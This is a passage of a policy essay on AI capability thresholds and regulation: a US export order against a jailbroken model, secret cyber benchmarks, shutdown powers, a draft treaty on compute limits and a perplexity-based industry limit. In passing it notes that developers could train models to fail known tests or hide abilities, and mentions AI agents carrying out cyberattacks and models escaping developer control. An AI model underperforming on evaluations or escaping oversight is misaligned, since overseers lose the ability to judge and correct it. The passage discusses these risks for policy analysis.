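Rozenshtein considers the government's legal theory at least plausible, particularly for the weights and for outputs that could help with a cyberattack. But the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

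On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions. They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order rescinded, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). With a published threshold, most of these answers would have been known in advance.

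### What the order taught other developers

The June order showed that the government was willing to withdraw a product with hundreds of millions of users, which developers might have doubted before. This made its later requests more credible. When the government asked OpenAI that month to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, the company agreed, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't "optimal". OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but it had now seen what could follow a refusal.

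Developers could learn much less from the order about how to avoid punishment. A threat makes companies more careful only if being careful makes punishment less likely. Suppose a shutdown would cost a developer $1 billion, and it expects one after 50% of careless releases and 10% of careful ones. Being careful saves it $400 million on average. If it instead expects a shutdown after 40% of careful releases, being careful saves only $100 million, which may be less than the safeguards cost. According to Anthropic, testers at Commerce's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, even before the new classifier. Other developers could conclude that strong safeguards offer little protection from punishment.

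They could also conclude that the government was punishing a company it disliked. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities, and that Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But the government lifted the controls once Anthropic had fixed the flaw, which also fits a sincere worry about the jailbreak. Because it had stated no standard, outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

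Developers are also likely to learn to be careful about outside testers. Amazon's researchers found a weakness, which is what developers want from such tests, but the finding led to an 18-day shutdown. A developer that fears the same may give outsiders less access or insist on hearing about problems first. Anthropic instead invited more researchers to submit jailbreaks and promised to tell the government quickly about significant ones.

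It also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. An agreed scale could help a government distinguish a flaw worth fixing from one that justifies a shutdown, though the companies drafting this one would also be subject to it.

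### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, ten days before Lutnick's letter, Donald Trump signed an order on testing frontier models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the score or level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of secret government networks, decides which models are covered after consulting other officials.

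The review is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If so, the developer can give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners with the government. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

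The order names someone to decide and keeps the limit secret, but attaches no penalty to crossing it. It also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Lutnick's letter made that reassurance hard to rely on. A developer that skipped the review and then released a model with a weakness could reasonably expect an export order, which is why Spencer Fane calls the voluntary framework coercive in practice. Another law firm's analysis, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), had already described the framework as having "mandatory implications".

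OpenAI wanted CAISI, a civilian body, to do the testing instead of the NSA, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026) reports that OpenAI would also make federal evaluation of the most capable models mandatory but let the company decide whether to release them. That would produce better information about dangerous models, but regulators could not use it to stop a release.

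### Secret and public thresholds

There are good reasons to keep a benchmark like the NSA's secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to fail them, or stop improving it just below the threshold. Published questions would also show foreign attackers which techniques worry American officials most. And the NSA can make a secret test harder as models improve without having to defend each change in public.

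Secrecy also means that a company deciding whether to spend billions on a new model can't predict whether the government will want to review it. Executive Order 14409 reduces this problem by letting developers ask, but only once they have a model under development. Secrecy makes it easier for a government to be arbitrary, because nobody outside it can check whether the NSA treats a favoured company and an unpopular one alike. It also makes it easier to be lenient, because voters and Congress can't object if they never hear that officials ignored a crossing.

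A government could publish a description of the capability that concerns it, such as breaking into well-defended systems without human help, and say what happens to a model that has it, but keep the test tasks classified. A congressional committee could check that officials had applied the tests equally. Developers could still try to train their models to hide the ability, but that is harder than training them to fail known tasks.

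### Published thresholds in Europe and the American states

The EU's AI Act sets a public threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The developer of a general-purpose model above it must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is just as capable as those above. The arbitrariness of the number therefore matters less, because it only determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case for an exception.

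The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order safeguards, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 40 billion euros, the maximum would be 1.2 billion euros.

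Four months is too short to judge whether the Commission will use these powers, especially as it must hear a company's side before fining it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites the analyst Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. Companies in the EU therefore know where the threshold is but have little evidence of what will happen if they cross it, which is the reverse of the situation under the American order in June.

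California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest requirements are for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They must also publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes their own promises legally binding. They can still change the framework if they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days.

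| Rule | What triggers it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | A secret cyber benchmark | None |
| Commerce's order of June 2026 | Nothing announced beforehand | Criminal and civil penalties |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | 3% of turnover or 15 million euros, and withdrawal from the market |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in revenue for most duties | $1 million per violation |
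| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. It would probably worry more about the embarrassment of losing in court. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* explains that OpenAI's June blueprint proposed basing a federal law on such state measures, including Illinois's SB 315.

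These laws are also open to salami tactics. Schwab and colleagues describe a comparison of the reporting rules in SB 53 and the AI Act, which found that neither law adds up related incidents that are individually too small to count. For example, five cyberattacks that each caused $300 million of damage could all fall below a $1 billion limit, even though they caused $1.5 billion of damage together. The comparison also found that neither law requires reports of near misses, which are often the best warning that a limit is about to fail.

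In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks its agents carried out, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The lawsuit is an early test of whether the state will confront one of its largest companies, but it concerns harm that had already happened.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court on 12 November to freeze development of the most advanced models. Their complaint quotes the four companies' executives on the danger of catastrophe. No court has ruled on the suit. If it succeeds, executives at other companies may decide it is safer to say less about the risks of their models.

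### Why most bans cover uses

Schwab and colleagues studied the rules of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. They counted a developer as frontier if it had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53. The prohibitions they found concern what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do.

This is partly because a government can punish a local police force or bank that misuses an AI system much more easily than it can order a company in San Francisco to change a model. Violations of a ban on use are also easier to prove. But a regulator that acts only after a forbidden use usually acts after someone has been hurt. That may be acceptable for an unfair loan decision, but it is a poor way to deal with a model that can help someone start an epidemic.

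Many of the other rules have little force. Only 22% of the provisions in the survey are in binding law, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models can act on what they find. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the survey requires a model's developer to evaluate it. The percentages are only a rough guide to how strict a country is, because they count a minor guideline the same as a major ban. Even so, they suggest that most of these governments are building ways to detect a dangerous capability but no way to respond to it, which is the problem Iklé described in arms control.

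### Who should be able to halt a model

After the summer's cyberattacks by AI agents, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used a September order to ask for ways to strengthen the state's AI laws, including the ability to shut models down. Anthropic and OpenAI sent proposals in October.

Anthropic wants courts to decide whether to block dangerous AI models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*, describes a system in which independent evaluators report such models to the state's attorney general. If the attorney general saw a near-term risk of catastrophe, he could ask a judge to stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. Developers would pay for the evaluators through a state-run fund. UA.News' *Anthropic proposes courts block dangerous AI models* says that Anthropic opposed mandatory kill switches,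 but Stanciuc reports that the company agreed every leading developer should be able to shut its models down quickly, while warning that a law covering only shutdowns could give false comfort.

OpenAI would require developers to build shutdown mechanisms and use them when a serious threat arises. In a letter summarised in the Russian article *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), it argues that no single switch could work for every system. Depending on the problem, a company might have to stop a training run, isolate an agent, cut off its internet access or suspend a whole service. OpenAI did not support court orders to block risky models. Without them, the developer would normally decide whether its own model had become a threat, and it would have the same reasons to hesitate as a company enforcing its own safety framework.

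The state's expert group went further than either company. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that officials could order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The developer could then challenge the order in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would work and lift it once the danger had passed.

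Whether officials should act before a judge reviews the evidence depends on the likely harm from waiting. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a model is about to cause a disaster. Halting it immediately is worthwhile if leaving a dangerous model running for a day would do more than nine times as much harm as needlessly shutting down a safe one for a day. An attack on a power grid could easily meet that condition, but a jailbreak that reveals only flaws any other model could find would not. Judges can also issue emergency orders within hours, so the two approaches differ less in practice.

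Cutting off one agent or one customer may matter more than switching off a model used by hospitals and banks, because the smaller threat is easier to believe.

The experts also proposed shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and letting the state limit the use of AI to design new AI. They suggested that officials, rather than developers, could assign auditors to evaluations. A METR employee had told a state Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies that hire them. None of these proposals is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

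Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Washington that sets a much higher threshold. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that a federal judge in Washington, D.C., could suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request. The model would have to pose an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its escape from the developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model, and the bill would override some state AI laws.

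If Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 jailbreak is right, this bill would have required a judge to refuse an order like Lutnick's. That would protect developers from arbitrary shutdowns, but it might also protect a dangerous model. A model that could help make a biological weapon might do so next week or never, so it would be hard to prove that the threat was imminent. The draft also lets developers pay their evaluators directly, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This is a weaker safeguard than the state-run fund Anthropic proposed in California. Companies have to follow such rules, and their technical advice is useful, but legislators have good reason to check a threshold drafted by a company it would bind.

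Rival federal bills would give officials more power. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt deployment of dangerous models. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would let officials order companies to stop models that threaten human life or the economy. Senators from both parties discussed a bill in September that would let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court, but Congress had not advanced it after the election recess.

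All these powers are weaker against a model whose weights are public. As OpenAI noted in its letter, a developer cannot always switch off copies running on other people's machines. A government therefore has to act before the developer releases such a model.

A power to block releases also does not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. To enforce the legal speed limit on AI development that Amodei wants, a regulator would need authority over training runs and a way to monitor the companies' work as it happened. It would also have to decide when a run was too fast or too dangerous before there was a finished model to test. An American regulator with that authority could slow every developer in the United States at once, so they would no longer fear being overtaken by one another, though they would still fear being overtaken by China.

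## Proposals for AI thresholds agreed between rivals

No government or AI developer has yet agreed with a rival to stop at a shared threshold, so the only evidence on whether such an agreement would hold comes from analysis and analogies with arms control. The numbers in the proposals are mostly their designers' guesses.

### A draft treaty

One of the most detailed designs comes from MIRI, the nonprofit that criticised MAIM. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. The treaty would stop developers from training more capable general-purpose models, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing ones.

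The team would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft therefore limits computation:

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, then written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of a model older than the treaty | Banned |

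The ban proposed by Scher and colleagues would start at a tenth of the training computation at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties. It would have outlawed DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high could be disastrous. They point out that the 1922 naval treaty also set limits below what its members already had and required them to scrap ships.

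Other proposals set very different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify compute limits, with bans starting anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A government that disliked one figure could therefore easily find an expert who preferred another.

A low limit also gives other countries time to react. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, running at 40% of their top speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours and 10^26 in about a month. If models became dangerous at 10^26, a ban at 10^24 would leave most of that month for a response, while a ban at 10^26 would leave none. The 2015 agreement with Iran applied the same idea by lengthening the time Iran needed to produce material for a bomb.

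### Finding the chips and watching them

Under the draft, any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that its government had declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, so a hobbyist could not break the ban by accident. A cheat could split a large run among many small sites. The draft would count their chips as one cluster because they work together, but inspectors would still have to find the sites.

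Each country would have 120 days to locate its larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and list them. It would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Governments could also demand inspections of a rival's undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues insist on tracking down chips that companies have already bought, because China and the United States would otherwise each assume that the other was hiding some.

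Inspectors would then have to determine whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. Until engineers build tamper-resistant monitors into the chips, inspectors would probably need continuing physical access to them. Before approving a medium-sized training run, inspectors would examine its code and check that it used only techniques on an approved list.

### Responding to a violation

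A country that discovered a banned training run on its territory would have to report it and stop it. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so other governments would not have to prove the violator's intent. Governments have argued for years about intent in the case of Iran's nuclear program.

Members would first respond to a determined violator with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project. This last step again relies on deterrence by sabotage, but members would have agreed on the line and inspectors would monitor it. Sabotage would also be easier because the chips would be in known locations. Scher and colleagues count that as an advantage, though a government that feared attack might refuse inspections for the same reason.

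Enforcement would be hardest against the two leading members. They would initially be the only members of the treaty's Executive Council, where every proactive decision needs the consent of both. The council therefore could not act against either, and each government would have to be ready to act alone to enforce the treaty against the other.

Whether a leader would confront a violator depends heavily on how dangerous the leader thinks superintelligence is. Suppose a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, confronting the violator would do 50, and the embarrassment of backing down would do 10. A leader who thinks the violation has a 10% chance of causing the disaster expects 110 units of harm from backing down, and will confront the violator. A leader who puts the chance at 2% expects only 30, and will probably accept an excuse. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried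 enough in mid-2025 to sign such a treaty. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building, but leaders who were worried enough to sign might be less worried by the time a violation occurred.

### How better algorithms erode the limit

A fixed compute limit grows weaker as developers learn to do more with the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP today, the requirement would fall like this:

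| Years from now | FLOP needed for the same model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 |

A ban at 10^24 would therefore stop covering the dangerous model during the fifth year. The limit on unmonitored chips would weaken too. Next year, sixteen chips could do what takes 48 today, so to keep the same protection, the limit would have to fall to about five chips next year and to less than one after three years.

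Progress may also come in jumps. The team cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors might have little warning of the next such invention.

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests giving an international agency the power to lower the limit when algorithms improve. The MIRI draft includes a similar power, but an emergency change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. A country that had just found a better algorithm could make the change lapse by refusing approval. Under snapback, by contrast, the sanctions on Iran returned by default.

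Lowering the limit also works only until it would cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. If a ban slowed the annual improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, the limit in the example would last more than 11 years instead of four. They think inspectors could monitor compliance because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and these people could be interviewed or encouraged to report violations. But while the limit is the treaty's easiest rule to verify, the research ban that protects it is the hardest, because a researcher can work out an idea on paper, without a data centre that a satellite could photograph.

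### Ending the halt, and promising to keep it

An agreement to stop needs exit conditions, the terms on which its members may start again. Scher and colleagues suggest several: researchers might need a years-long record of solving misalignment problems, experts might have to agree that the methods work, and governments might need strong controls on misuse.

These conditions are sensible but imprecise, and rivals would read them differently. A country that expected to win a renewed race would probably accept the evidence of safety sooner than one that expected to lose. If both had to agree before the halt ended, the weaker country could prolong it, and the stronger one might refuse to join for that reason. The Iran agreement avoided such arguments by setting dates, such as 15 years for the limit on enrichment, but a fixed date can arrive while the danger remains.

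The United States would also have to convince China that it would keep its word, even though it would be giving up a lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Chinese leaders would remember that Trump withdrew from the Iran agreement while Iran was mostly complying, and would wonder what a later president might do with an AI treaty.

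Destroying the chips would be the hardest commitment to reverse. The team notes that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, so it could not quickly break its promise. They decided against this because people would lose the use of today's models. Under their draft, a government that wanted to quit would need only to expel the inspectors and restart its machines, though the expulsion would at least warn its rivals.

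### When better verification makes agreement harder

In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, begins with that dispute because the numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept, not a scientific finding. The two sides settled for a treaty that did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

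Daley's test case is a much weaker agreement than MIRI's. The United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size before it began and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to stop training, but each would give up some secrecy in return for warning of what its rival was doing.

To check that a run was the size its owner had declared, monitors might need to know how many chips a site had, how they were connected, how heavily they were used and for what. The same information could show monitors how quickly the country could gather computing power in a crisis, which sites did military work, and how a leading developer organised its research. This is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Daley adds that better technology can make the trade-off worse.

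The software that finds hidden training runs can also extract secrets from apparently harmless records, including old ones that a rival has stored. A government therefore has to consider what future software might reveal, as well as today's. Better analysis could even reduce detection if it leads the inspected country to share fewer records. In an invented example, better software would raise the share of hidden runs that monitors detect from 70% to 90%, but the inspected country, worried about what else they will learn, withholds half its records, and detection falls to 50%.

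Missing records leave more doubt about whether the other side is cheating. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which renew the fear of spying. American opponents of a nuclear test ban did something similar when they argued that the Soviet Union could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but it was uncertain how easily anyone could use it, and they stressed the most alarming assumptions.

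Daley proposes slowing this cycle with monitors that separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected country check what they collected. The INF Treaty's missile sensor is a partial precedent, but unlike a missile's shape, what a chip is doing can change within moments through software. Daley accepts that nobody has shown such monitoring would work against a hostile state.

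He also recommends that both countries test verification methods together before they negotiate. Scientists spent two decades developing methods to verify the later ban on all nuclear tests, a pace far too slow for AI. He wants the countries to agree in advance on graduated penalties, such as stricter inspections or lost access to each other's markets.

Daley identifies a way for negotiations to fail, but not how often they would. His argument also assumes that both governments want warning more than surprise. He acknowledges that a government has little reason to declare anything if it expects a short lead in AI to give it lasting dominance.

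### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The dialogue and incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 are even more modest than Daley's test case. The dialogue is for exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

An incident channel needs its own threshold, because officials have to know what is serious enough to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Officials using Triolo's trigger would warn each other of many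 harmless intrusions, but if they waited for the kind of harm Chan described, they might stay silent until an agent had done real damage.

Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Without a federal law requiring such reports, Washington might learn of an incident too late to warn anyone. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of mid-November, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

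Before Trump and Xi Jinping met again, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

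The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", a change from his earlier reluctance to restrict AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that Trump did not say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This is the closest the two countries have come to a shared limit on AI, and it restricts how they use AI rather than how capable the AI is. Bessent did not say what counts as "major" or how either side would check. A satellite can show that missiles have been launched but not whether an officer or a computer decided to launch them. The promise may still be fairly safe to rely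 on, since neither government has an obvious interest in letting software start a war.

A promise to hold back AI development would be much harder to believe. In the same interview, Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American developers to keep their lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Those restrictions may be justified, but they give Beijing reason to suspect that Washington wants only China to slow down. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

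### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on international bans on the most dangerous uses and kinds of AI by the end of 2026. Campaigners presented it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site, counted more than 200 signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the former Irish president Mary Robinson.

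The call left governments to decide what to ban but suggested examples, including letting AI launch nuclear weapons and building systems that people cannot shut down. It proposed a clear list of prohibitions, independent verification and an international body to oversee them. It did not specify what would happen to a country that ignored the ban.

A year later, 22 political leaders signed a separate statement on frontier AI. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that they asked UN members to consider an institution that could verify standards and convene governments when AI crossed defined capability thresholds. The statement named no thresholds, and a meeting is a weak response to crossing one. The listed signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada and Australia but not the leaders of the United States or China, where nearly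 all frontier developers are based.

On 23 November 2026, five weeks before the deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within the next year, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported from the same summit in Barbados that he was still urging them to begin discussions. Governments had not started negotiating that framework, let alone the bans the campaigners wanted.

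Emmanuel Macron made a more forceful proposal to the summit, arguing that developers should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a voluntary statement, before they could sell in a market. If enough large economies required this, they could penalise a developer without the approval of the Security Council or the developer's home government. They would first have to turn the principles into rules precise enough to tell whether a developer had broken them.

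### A limit agreed between developers

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on their own limits. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggested basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Its log-perplexity is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual next token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would score zero. Researchers usually use natural logarithms, so a score of 0.99 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

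Pachocki published several of OpenAI's scores and the abilities that appeared with them:

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | More transformative abilities, not yet known |

OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before anyone crosses it. His example of such an achievement is a successor to the current method of monitoring models, which relies on reading the reasoning they write out before they answer. He did not choose a number for the limit. According to the Reuters report relayed in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he also did not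 specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

Perplexity has advantages over both compute and tests of dangerous abilities. Developers can measure it throughout training, so they could stop before reaching the limit. It also reflects gains from more efficient algorithms, which let a developer train a more capable model while staying below a compute limit. For this reason, an employee of METR, writing in a personal capacity, called perplexity much better than compute alone.

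Perplexity is also an incomplete measure. Pachocki acknowledges that teaching a model to reason step by step can make it far more capable without changing its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress between them.

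Scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because each company divides text differently. Suppose one model splits a page into 250 tokens with an average score of 0.8, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average of 1.0. Both total 200, so they predict the page equally well, but the first appears better because its average is lower. Testers could correct for this by dividing each total by the number of characters in the page. The choice of text is a bigger problem, because OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, which its rivals cannot see. An independent tester could instead use a secret collection of new text, though a developer might still train its model to do badly on that kind of text.

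Equal improvements in the score may also represent very different gains. Part of any text is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If the lowest were 0.6, a model that went from 0.8 to 0.7 would have removed half of its avoidable error, and a further improvement of 0.05 would remove half of what remained. Developers could therefore set a limit that looked close to their present models but was a long way off.

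OpenAI gave up at least a modest advantage by publishing the scores, which let competitors see how its training was progressing. Sam Altman also endorsed common limits. If OpenAI leads on this measure, it would reach a shared limit first and have to wait while others caught up, so the proposal is more persuasive than a request for rules that would bind only its rivals.

### Who would punish a developer that broke the pact?

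An outside tester with access to training records could probably detect a developer that crossed the limit. Punishing the violator is harder, because the obvious response is for the other developers to resume training. If the violation took two months to discover, the violator would keep a two-month lead and face no penalty. Iklé found the same weakness in restorative measures.

Each developer could deposit money that it would forfeit by breaking the agreement, or chip suppliers and cloud companies could agree to stop serving a violator. But to deter violations, a deposit would have to be worth more than winning the race, and the suppliers often invest in the developers or compete with them. The agreement would also not bind companies that refused to sign.

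Competition law is a further obstacle. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between companies to delay better products plainly restrains it. A safety motive may not be enough to excuse them. An engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, holding that Congress, not the engineers, should decide whether competition was bad for the public. Developers would face less legal risk if they shared test methods and each decided independently when to stop, but that would no longer be a binding pact.

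European law leaves more room for such agreements. In 1999, the European Commission allowed most of Europe's washing-machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, because buyers and the environment would benefit. AI developers could make a similar argument about safety, though they would be withholding their best products instead of their worst.

The American government could remove much of the legal risk by supervising the pact. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against competition claims when they carry out certain voluntary agreements under government oversight, and officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Congress wrote that law mainly to increase production, so a court might not accept its use to slow production. A new law could explicitly authorise the limit and let a regulator like the one Amodei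 has proposed punish anyone who crossed it, so developers would not have to rely on one another for enforcement.
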